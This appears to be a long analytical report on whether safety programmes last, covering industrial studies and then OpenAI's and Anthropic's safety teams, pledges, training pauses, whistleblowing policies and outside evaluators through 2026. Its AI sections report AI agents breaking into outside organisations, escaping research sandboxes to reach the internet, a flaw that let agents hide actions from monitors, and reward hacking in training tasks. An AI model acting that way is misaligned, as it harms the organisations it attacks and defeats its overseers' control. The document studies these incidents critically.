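The longest follow-up of a workplace safety method among these studies covers five years. In *Long-term evaluation of a behavior-based method for improving safety performance*, Krause, Seymour and Sloat (1999) combined results from 73 sites that had adopted behaviour-based safety, a method in which observers or fellow workers watch how people do a job, count the safe and unsafe acts, and show the group its results. The researchers compared each site's record before and after adoption and found continuing improvement.

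Krause had a commercial interest in the results, because he co-founded BST, a consultancy that sold the method, and the 73 sites were its clients. ISHN's *What happened to the behavior buzz* describes five- and six-figure consulting contracts for behaviour-based safety in the 1990s. Few other people would have had access to so many companies' injury records, and his interest doesn't make the results false, but it makes the choice of sites more important.

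A company that has given up on a method is less likely to keep sending its records to the consultants who sold it. Suppose 200 sites adopt a method that has no effect, and by chance injuries fall by 20 percent at half of them and rise by 20 percent at the other half. If 60 of the sites where injuries fell and 13 of the sites where they rose stay long enough to enter a study, those 73 will show an average fall of about 13 percent, even if all their records are accurate.

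Long follow-ups are especially prone to survivorship bias because each extra year gives disappointed managers another chance to drop out. Tucker and Singer cite an extreme case, an earlier programme of management visits at seven hospitals, only two of which kept it going for three years. Those two reported that staff views of safety had improved, but the study gave no results for the other five.

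Missing cases are much less of a problem in the Michigan study, because Pronovost and colleagues reported how many units had started and why 13 had left. They also repeated the analysis with only the 43 units that had reported without a break, and found much the same result. Readers can therefore judge how bad the missing cases would have to be to change the result. A comparable study of clients would report how many companies bought the service in the same years and what happened to each.

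None of these studies was fully independent, because people who had designed or sold the method helped to evaluate it in each one. Tucker and Singer are more convincing than most on this point because they published an unfavourable result for their own programme.

### Which practices have causal evidence

| Practice | Best comparison | Longest follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback to supervisors on what workers hear | Random assignment of 26 supervisors at one plant | Six to eight weeks after the feedback phase |
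| The same, with section and senior managers involved | Before and after at three plants | Four months after feedback ended |
| Visits by senior managers | Random selection of hospitals | The end of an 18-month programme |
| Solving easy problems; giving senior managers responsibility | Differences between hospitals that ran the visits | The same 18 months |
| Infection programme with monthly counts and executive involvement | Before and after at up to 103 units | Three years in the 2010 study |
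| Behaviour-based safety | Before and after at 73 clients | Five years |

Only supervisor feedback has randomised evidence in its favour. There is also causal evidence on senior managers' visits, but it counts against the visits, at least when a hospital asks staff to report problems faster than it can deal with them. Apart from Metro-North's dedicated programme manager, the other methods in the table have been tested only in comparisons whose results other changes could explain. The Metro-North arrangement has less support still, because nobody has compared it with anything.

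The trials with stronger designs had shorter follow-ups, partly because random assignment means persuading managers to do something they didn't choose, which they will accept only for a limited time. This leaves a gap in the evidence for the period when reporting programmes get into trouble, two or more years after the start.

### When the leadership changes

Leadership changes disrupted both randomised trials, and neither produced data on the effects of those changes. Zohar and Polachek could not carry out their one-year follow-up because new owners had taken over. Tucker and Singer excluded four of their 24 hospitals from the analysis because they completed at most one round of visits and supplied no data. One of the four closed, another company bought one, and two had major turnover among senior managers.

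Leaving the two hospitals with new senior managers out of the average was a reasonable way to find out what the visits do when hospitals carry them out. But the average then covers only hospitals whose leadership was stable enough to finish, so it is a poor guide to how long such programmes last. The two omitted hospitals are among the most useful in the study for that question, because the programme stopped there when its sponsors left.

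Some executives at Michigan's units must have left and been replaced over the three years. Pronovost and colleagues don't report how many left, or whether infections rose afterwards. The low average infection rate suggests that departures did not often ruin the programme, though rates could still have risen in a few units without changing the average much.

New leaders can also bring more support, so the effect of a leadership change on a safety programme probably depends a good deal on who they are. Shortly before the trial at the bakery plant, a multinational with a reputation for safety had become its majority shareholder. Supervisors there brought up safety in 54 percent of their exchanges before they received any feedback, far more than at the dairy or the refinery.

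A trial of this question would have to be large. Three of the 24 hospitals in Tucker and Singer's study changed hands or lost much of their senior management within 18 months. At that rate, researchers would need about 200 organisations to see around 50 such changes in three years. They would also need permission to keep collecting data under the new managers. The burden on the employer could be small, since the phone interviews at the manufacturing company took each worker only three to five minutes. But the managers most likely to refuse are probably those who have lost interest in the programme.

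## What AI companies have done with safety teams and promises

Nobody has run trials like these at AI companies. The available evidence is a record of what two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to do about safety and what they did once those promises became hard to keep. The record covers little more than three years, and the companies wrote much of it themselves.

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Anthropic makes Claude. Both employ safety teams that test new models for dangerous abilities, work on making models behave as intended (alignment) and design safeguards. Like the railroads' review teams, these teams depend on managers for staff and for a say in what the company does. They also need computing power, or compute, which the company could otherwise use to train its next product or serve its customers.

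The table lists the main promises and interventions through November 2026. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model. Reinforcement learning is a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own for long periods.

| Promise or step | Trigger | Resources pledged | Later change | Latest known status |
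|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment team, July 2023 | Fear of AI far more capable than people | 20 percent of the compute secured by then, over four years | OpenAI closed the team in May 2024 | Sources said the team never got the compute |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 | Models too dangerous for existing safeguards | A halt to development | Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 | Public goals and risk reports instead |
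| Anthropic's security drive, April 2026 | More capable models; heavy use of agents inside the company | About 150 product engineers and some researchers | Teams returned after meeting set criteria | Most had returned by early summer |
| OpenAI's first pause, summer 2026 | Its agents' attack on another company | Two weeks without some reinforcement learning; more monitoring | Work resumed in stages | Largest planned run restarted on 28 August |
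| Anthropic's pauses, summer 2026 | Its models' break-ins at three organisations | Several weeks without higher-risk reinforcement learning | Most of it resumed by 31 August | Some tasks still on hold at that date |
| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | A research model that reached the internet | 11 days without training its most capable models | Training resumed on 1 October | Internet access barred during training |
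| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unauthorised behaviour by the model | The release itself | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November | On sale, with more monitoring |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | A higher safety standard, with no incident | At least six weeks; more than 100 staff | None so far | Pretraining due in January 2027, or later |

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

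OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company gave itself four years to solve the problem, named Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike as the team's leaders, and dedicated 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team ten months after announcing it. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never given it the promised compute. Some of them may have resented the closure, but the claim is more credible because several people made it.

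The wording of the pledge makes any shortfall difficult to measure. OpenAI promised the compute "over the next four years" without a schedule, so it could have delivered most of it in the fourth year and still kept its promise. It also expected many other teams to contribute, and could have counted the compute they used. Even if the Superalignment team ran short of compute in its first year, nobody outside OpenAI could prove before July 2027 that the company had broken its promise.

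Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge in full, the compute promised to safety research would have become a smaller share of the total as the company grew, because the pledge covered a fifth of what OpenAI had in 2023 and nothing it acquired later. If the company's compute doubled every year, the promised amount would fall from 20 percent of the total to 10 percent after one year, 5 percent after two and little more than 1 percent after four.

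### Moving safety work into other teams

OpenAI's later changes are harder to judge because the work continued under other managers. When its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026, the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes this as part of a long series of safety departures and team closures. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also reports that one executive would run both research and safety.

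At the end of that month, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated this report and then added OpenAI's denial. The company said the team still existed, and that the leaders of its work on cybersecurity, on biology and chemistry, and on AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams had taken responsibility for some of these subjects, and nobody appears to have lost their job.

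There is a good case for having safety researchers work beside the people training a model, because they can influence it early, while a separate team may see it only when the company wants to release it. A separate office also does not guarantee independence. NASA, for example, let shuttle managers fund the people who checked them.

But Constantin points out that no single team now sees all the risks. A model's skill at hacking might make another danger worse, and specialists in separate teams could each miss the combination. An executive responsible for both research and safety also has to choose between them whenever staff or compute is short. And outsiders notice when a company closes a team with a name and a leader, but they are unlikely to notice when ten teams each spend slightly less time on safety.

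The organisation chart doesn't show whether OpenAI's safety work became weaker. It would be more useful to know whether safety staff could still stop something the company wanted to do. In September, about two months after the reported break-up, OpenAI held back a model because of its researchers' safety concerns, which is some evidence that they could.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy that ties the safeguards it promises to what its most capable models can do. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. The policy became known for Anthropic's promise to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

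Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that if one company stopped alone, less careful rivals would set the pace. Another argument was that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Many readers had nonetheless come to think that the policy bound the company.

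The argument about rivals is reasonable, since a pause does little good if somebody else builds the same system a few months later with fewer precautions. But the new condition removes the promise to pause when competition is close, which is when managers are most tempted to skip precautions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If that doesn't count as a significant lead, the condition for a pause will rarely be met.

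In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes risk reports and a "roadmap" of safety goals with target dates. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays for finding such weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, but a dated goal with a stated test is easier to check than a promised share of compute with no schedule.

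Anthropic has also changed its thresholds, the levels of danger that call for stronger safeguards. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes since the previous report to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company that sets a threshold before anyone has seen the models will probably need to revise it. But frequent revision makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a model is below a threshold only because the company changed it.

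In November, Anthropic said it had met the research threshold, which concerns AI doubling the speed at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the statement from a filing of 10 November for the company's share sale. Anthropic based it on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Anthropic could have waited for a model that clearly qualified, so this was the more cautious choice. Companies also have a legal reason to disclose risks when they sell shares, and it is unclear from the filing which motive mattered more.

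### A security drive before the break-ins

Anthropic's best-known transfer of staff began in early April 2026, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the early April date, and Fortune (2026) also dates its start to April. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes the transfer alongside the pauses of that summer, so readers could easily mistake it for a response to the break-ins.

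The company worried that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its newest models were attractive to thieves, and its staff were using large numbers of agents. Some researchers moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning to security work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had met them by early summer.

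That is a sensible way to end an emergency effort, because a team goes back when it has finished the work, not when managers lose patience, but it doesn't provide for security work that arises later. If defences decay as systems change, as Repenning and Sterman assumed of maintenance, some of the engineers would need to stay or be replaced. Anthropic's account doesn't include how many stayed or were replaced.

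In the same month, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks it trains models on. It had been creating these tasks faster than it could check them, and some let a model earn its reward by cheating. During the freeze, which lasted about a month, staff found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated those only after repairing them. Some flawed tasks still got through, in part because human reviewers had dismissed automated warnings as false alarms.

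Anthropic tested how much such flaws matter by training a model on 80 real environments where cheating had occurred or was possible. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems to a greater degree than any of the ordinary models tested. The experiment supports the company's view that checking environments prevents bad behaviour, but Anthropic ran it on its own models, and it can't show how many real incidents the checks prevented.

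The drive concentrated on Anthropic's own systems and missed evaluations, the tests of what a model can do, especially those run by outside companies. Claude later reached the internet from an outside company's misconfigured test environment. More of the same work might not have prevented the break-ins, so they are poor evidence that the engineers had gone back to product work too soon.

### The summer pauses

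On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 test runs and reported on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* also lists break-ins by AI systems from Meta and Google, so the problem was not limited to one company's safety arrangements.

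OpenAI first stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, then decided case by case which work could restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs, and OpenAI later said that it had restarted the run on 28 August. OpenAI made clear at the time that the pause did not cover all research, training or products.

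OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the compute used to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate leaves out the engineers' time and the delay to new models, which may have cost much more.

The monitoring that OpenAI introduced may be a better test of its commitment than the pause, because a pause ends by itself, while managers have to keep choosing to pay for monitoring, even in months when it finds nothing. OpenAI estimated that automated checks on its models' activity would add about 20 percent to the inference compute (the computing used to run a model) for the activity they cover. This figure is unrelated to the 20 percent promised in 2023.

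OpenAI later cited the pause as proof that it would slow or stop work when it could not make a system safe enough. The pause shows that the company was willing to delay valuable work after a public incident, but it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do about a risk that had not yet embarrassed it. OpenAI also decides for itself what risk is unacceptable.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests too. It also stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks while it built software to detect and block escape attempts. By 31 August the tests and most of the training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual check or better software. The partial restart fits the company's explanation that it was waiting for safeguards. If it had lost patience, it would have had less reason to keep anything on hold.

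### OpenAI's second pause

In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, for 11 days. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company repaired the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and restarted training on 1 October.

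OpenAI can fairly say that it ended this pause because it had completed the repairs. But it had also strengthened its systems during the August pause, and a model got out about a month after the company announced those improvements. The August work was therefore incomplete, although a longer pause might not have found this error.

A period without incidents after the restart would be little proof of safety, just as years without an explosion are little proof that a refinery is safe. The agents' attempts to break out are better evidence because they test directly for weaknesses before an accident happens.

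In a pilot review earlier in 2026, outside reviewers found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had since patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified this.

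### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, during the second pause. It had already built the model, so giving up the release meant losing sales and might mean losing customers to a rival. The decision is hard to explain as mere publicity, since OpenAI could have promised more safeguards and released the model anyway.

OpenAI soon followed with a successor, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra to paying ChatGPT subscribers and businesses in November. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity risk "critical" and its biological and chemical risk "high". It was the company's first public model with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests.

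The quick replacement would make sense if OpenAI had either solved the problem with GPT-6.1 or become willing to accept more risk. The ratings don't distinguish between these explanations, because they describe what a model can do, while the concern about GPT-6.1 was whether it stayed within the limits set for it. Results from the same tests of unauthorised behaviour on both models would be much more informative.

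### Three dismissed researchers

Around the time training resumed, OpenAI dismissed three employees from its safety and alignment teams, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. They alleged that the company had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his final call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any company intellectual property.

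OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, in the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It also endorsed the researchers' call to keep advanced models' behaviour open to monitoring, and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors.

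Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule by raising a legitimate concern. Airlines and railroads had similar disputes over workers who reported their own errors. But an airline's review committee included a union representative and a regulator, while OpenAI relied on its own investigation and kept the details private.

The three warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because colleagues who can't see the evidence have to guess what is safe to say. Someone both sides trust might prevent some of the damage by examining the case and publishing a conclusion without the confidential material.

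### Anthropic's delay after its share sale

Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, and the shares began trading on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that Anthropic wanted time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model works. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the dangers of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it.

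The delay differs from the summer pauses because no incident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial in such a close race. For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is nearly half of its lead. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people, including senior technical leaders, to safety projects, after transferring dozens earlier.

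Investors did not obviously object to the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Shares rise for many reasons, especially in their second week of trading, so the increase does not show that investors welcomed the delay. But because the price rose, Anthropic's managers had not yet had to defend a safety decision while it was falling.

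The effect on Anthropic's overall pace may also be small. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Suppose that rate continued and the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, which it would not. Anthropic would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as in about 92 weeks at the old rate.

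The blogger thezvi judges in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, and sometimes does not. Its actions in 2026 fit that judgement. In February it gave up a general promise to pause, and in November it chose a costly delay that its policy apparently no longer required. Managers who take safety seriously can act without a binding promise, but the promise would matter more if they left or changed their minds. Anthropic can still extend the delay if its safeguards are not good enough by January, and that decision will test the company more than announcing the delay did.

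### What outsiders cannot see

Most of these judgements would be easier with figures that the companies keep private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. People given inside access may also be unable to share what they learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that reviewers had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it.

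Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the missing details made the reviewers' work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that other developers could learn from those details how to go faster. That is a good reason to hide training methods, but a weaker one for hiding the share of compute that safety researchers receive. Rivals would learn little about how to build a model from that share, but outsiders could use it to check whether a pledge like OpenAI's was being kept.

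The number of safety staff at a company is hard to interpret without its total headcount. Suppose 300 of a company's 3,000 employees, or 10 percent, work on safety. The company announces that it has transferred 100 more people to safety, but it has also grown to 5,000 employees, so the share has fallen to 8 percent. Outsiders would also need to know how long the transfers lasted and whether those people had the right skills.

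Requests that managers refuse are even harder to find. Companies announce pauses and transfers, but they have no reason to announce that they refused a safety team more compute, more time before a release or another month of testing. Former employees and anonymous sources sometimes reveal such refusals, but they are more likely to speak when they are unhappy. The public record therefore contains the companies' most visible efforts and their critics' worst experiences, but very little about what happens in an ordinary month.

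## Whether the industrial evidence applies to AI companies

Researchers followed railroads, mines and hospitals for years, counting repairs, hours and accidents. Outsiders cannot yet study AI companies this way, so it matters how far the industrial findings apply to them. AI safety teams share some problems with railroad review teams, such as the difficulty of proving what they prevented. But AI products change within months, and most AI staff have neither a union nor a neutral body to take their reports.

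### Benefits that nobody can count

Losing control of an AI system has no agreed definition, unlike a derailment. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Those cases could range from trivial to very serious, and nobody can work out a rate without the number of tests. If OpenAI watches its agents more closely next year, the count may rise while the danger falls, as happened with run-through switches at one of the railroads.

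AI companies have an advantage over railroads, because agents leave records that staff can search for close calls nobody reported. Anthropic found its own break-ins this way. However, the airport near Washington also had automatic records, and reviewers saw no near collision in them. The Attorney General similarly alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. If that is true, better detection would have helped less than someone with the time and authority to act.

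Safety research can also improve the product. Customers want a model that does what they ask, so managers have a commercial reason to pay for some alignment work even if they lose interest in safety. Monitoring and containment add little that a customer would notice, and they slow research down. Support may therefore fade faster for monitoring and containment than for that alignment work, and a company could truthfully report rising spending on safety while cutting the work that only prevents harm. I know of no published figures that would test this.

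### How soon neglect does damage

The capability trap depends on a delay before the damage shows. In the earlier workshop example, output took about 11 months to fall below its old level, but it would take just over two months if capability decayed by 10 percent a month instead of 2. Defences at AI companies may well decay that fast, since each new model can be better at getting round controls built for the last one. A manager who took engineers off security in spring could face an incident by summer, while still in the same job and able to see the connection. This should make the trap weaker than in a factory.

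Fast change also makes it harder to tell what caused an incident. If the model, the staff and the software have all changed since spring, a manager can blame the new model for an incident that engineers who are no longer there would have prevented. An AI company might have the same trouble over three months that the carmaker's product development initiative had over three years.

Some damage could also take much longer to appear. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that severe risks can arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training. Apollo evaluates AI models and was preparing to offer the early testing it recommended, so it had an interest in the argument. But the Hugging Face attack happened during research, so a test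 of the finished model would have come too late.

The industrial evidence probably applies better to flaws that pass from one model to the next than to weak containment, which can cause an embarrassing incident within weeks.

### When safety staff leave

Railroad programmes suffered when managers who had championed them moved on. At OpenAI, many of the known departures have been safety staff, while the chief executive has stayed. Nobody has yet seen how safety work at OpenAI or Anthropic fares under a new chief executive, so the industrial evidence on successors is a warning that remains untested at these companies.

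Individual AI researchers have more influence than most railroad workers. KJZZ reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned after the Hugging Face attack with dire warnings about the technology, and that lawmakers took notice. In July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed, put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10 percent of all staff at such companies, in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

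Resigning in protest reduces this influence. Suppose 30 people on a safety team of 100 would openly oppose a dangerous release. If 20 of them resign over an earlier decision, only 10 of the remaining 80 would oppose the release. A pilots' union, by contrast, could refuse to renew an agreement and still negotiate its replacement.

### How staff report a concern

Airlines and railroads built their programmes so that people could admit their own mistakes. AI companies' published policies are mostly for objecting to something the company or a colleague has done, which requires a different kind of protection.

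In its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2026) treats misconduct and AI safety concerns separately. Suppose an engineer thinks a test environment is too weak to contain the model her colleagues want to run in it. OpenAI encourages her to raise this in ordinary discussion. If that fails, she can go to the Compliance team or use the company's Integrity Line, where she can report and answer questions anonymously. Compliance consults experts and checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It may decide that they did, or take the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or a committee of the board. It then tells her that the review is over.

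OpenAI says its review of AI safety concerns is not a formal investigation. For alleged misconduct, it promises an investigator who gathers documents and interviews people, and it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It sets no such deadlines for AI safety concerns. The distinction is reasonable in principle, because two competent engineers can disagree about a test environment without either doing anything wrong. But a review of who made a decision, and on what information, can end without removing the hazard.

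The biggest difference from the railroads is that OpenAI does not promise to spare people punishment for their own mistakes if they report them. It does forbid retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. An engineer who had left the test environment open to the internet would have less reason to speak up than a train driver with a waiver.

OpenAI protects reports to public authorities, such as regulators, Congress and the California Attorney General. Its list does not include research organisations, and OpenAI treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. The dispute over the three dismissed researchers concerns roughly this kind of disclosure. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for an outside investigation, allowed by OpenAI, of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it had dismissed him because of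 how he communicated with METR, one of the two organisations investigating. OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its rules more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Korbak's colleague Mikita Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the case to end its relationship with METR, but in November OpenAI announced further work with METR.

AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI, had reviewed OpenAI's earlier three-page policy and made 13 recommendations. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new version at least partly met eight of them, and called it the most comprehensive policy at any leading AI company. AIWI still could not tell how independent Compliance was, whether staff could enforce the promise against retaliation, or how someone could appeal. OpenAI also gave no sign that it would publish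 how often people used the system or what resulted.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a narrower policy for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software, but the reports go to Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Officer, or to its president if they concern that officer (AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025)). Anthropic also promised to monitor how well the reporting policy works. Two months later, it removed commitments from the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the reporting channel covered less.

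The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), published just before these two documents, scored eight companies on items worth up to 10 points each. Google averaged 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7 and Meta 2.2. None of the other four scored above 1. The top three scores are too close to rank those companies, and written policies are weak evidence of how managers treat people who report concerns.

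Fear of losing money may discourage reports more than it did at the railroads. Most OpenAI staff have no guaranteed term of employment and could lose lucrative future payouts if dismissed, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* Until 2024, OpenAI also made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned, according to The Information.

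AIWI runs a service that is closer to a neutral report-taker. Employees can anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The answers may help them decide whether a worry is justified, but the experts cannot investigate the company or send it a full report the way NASA does for the railroads.

### Competition during a boom

The leading AI companies do not appear to be short of money. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). These companies look more like the metal mines when prices were high, and stopping work cost the most, than like companies struggling with debt. An AI company can raise its safety budget every year and still refuse to spare its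 best engineers or the compute for a long test.

An AI company that stops may fall behind a rival and lose customers it cannot win back, whereas a mine that stops for repairs mainly loses that day's production. The pressure to cut safety work is therefore probably stronger at AI companies than any the mining study measured. This pressure also affects all the leading companies at once. The employees' letter in July asked the US government to set the pace, which would mean that no company had to slow down alone.

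Rivals can also push each other to promise more, though matching a rival's promise is much easier than keeping it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to give outside evaluators employee-like access after Anthropic made the same commitment.

Competition also makes sharing lessons harder. Offshore oil companies pooled their safety records once the law kept those records from courts and regulators. AI companies would also have to worry about what competitors could learn, because the details that explain a risk can reveal how a company trains its models.

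### What the law can require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires some staff protections that a company might otherwise withdraw. Developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and must not retaliate. They must also send whistleblowers monthly updates during an investigation, report quarterly to officers and directors on the channel's use, and remind employees of their rights every year. AIWI noted that OpenAI's January policy did not commit to those updates, reports or reminders, though the company may provide them in practice. Monthly updates would have addressed the railroad workers' complaint about missing feedback.

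OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company manages catastrophic risks for the purposes of the California law. OpenAI also designed it to meet the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Published frameworks let outsiders compare a company's conduct with its own procedures, but outsiders cannot tell from the frameworks alone how many people carry those procedures out.

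European staff have some further rights. According to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, the law there may protect someone who goes to the press, for instance when an authority has failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. It can also protect former employees, job applicants and suppliers. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

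The strongest pressure on OpenAI so far comes from older laws. On 16 November, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI under the state's rules on unfair business practices and public nuisance. He is asking for a court order requiring the company to develop and test its models safely (Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*). Such an order could stay in force through a change of managers or a bad financial year, when a voluntary promise might be dropped.

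No court has tested the allegations. The Attorney General accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages. In a reply quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI called its investigation extensive and transparent, and objected that the state had singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has.

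The suit could also discourage companies from disclosing incidents, because it uses OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control against it. Reuters found that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. On 16 September OpenAI had promised to lean towards disclosure even when it was unsure how much an incident mattered. A confidential channel like the offshore programme's might bring in more reports, but it would also hide from the public the failures that led to the suit. Congress is debating compulsory security audits, which would at least not depend on a company's willingness to report incidents.

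### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outside evaluators access on quite different terms.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with employee-like access; publishes without approval |
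| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Narrower access; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring | Sets its own priorities within agreed limits |
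| Transluce | OpenAI | The company's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; publishes some findings |

METR's staff at Anthropic have office space, company computers and about the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto a finding, and METR may publicly object to a redaction.

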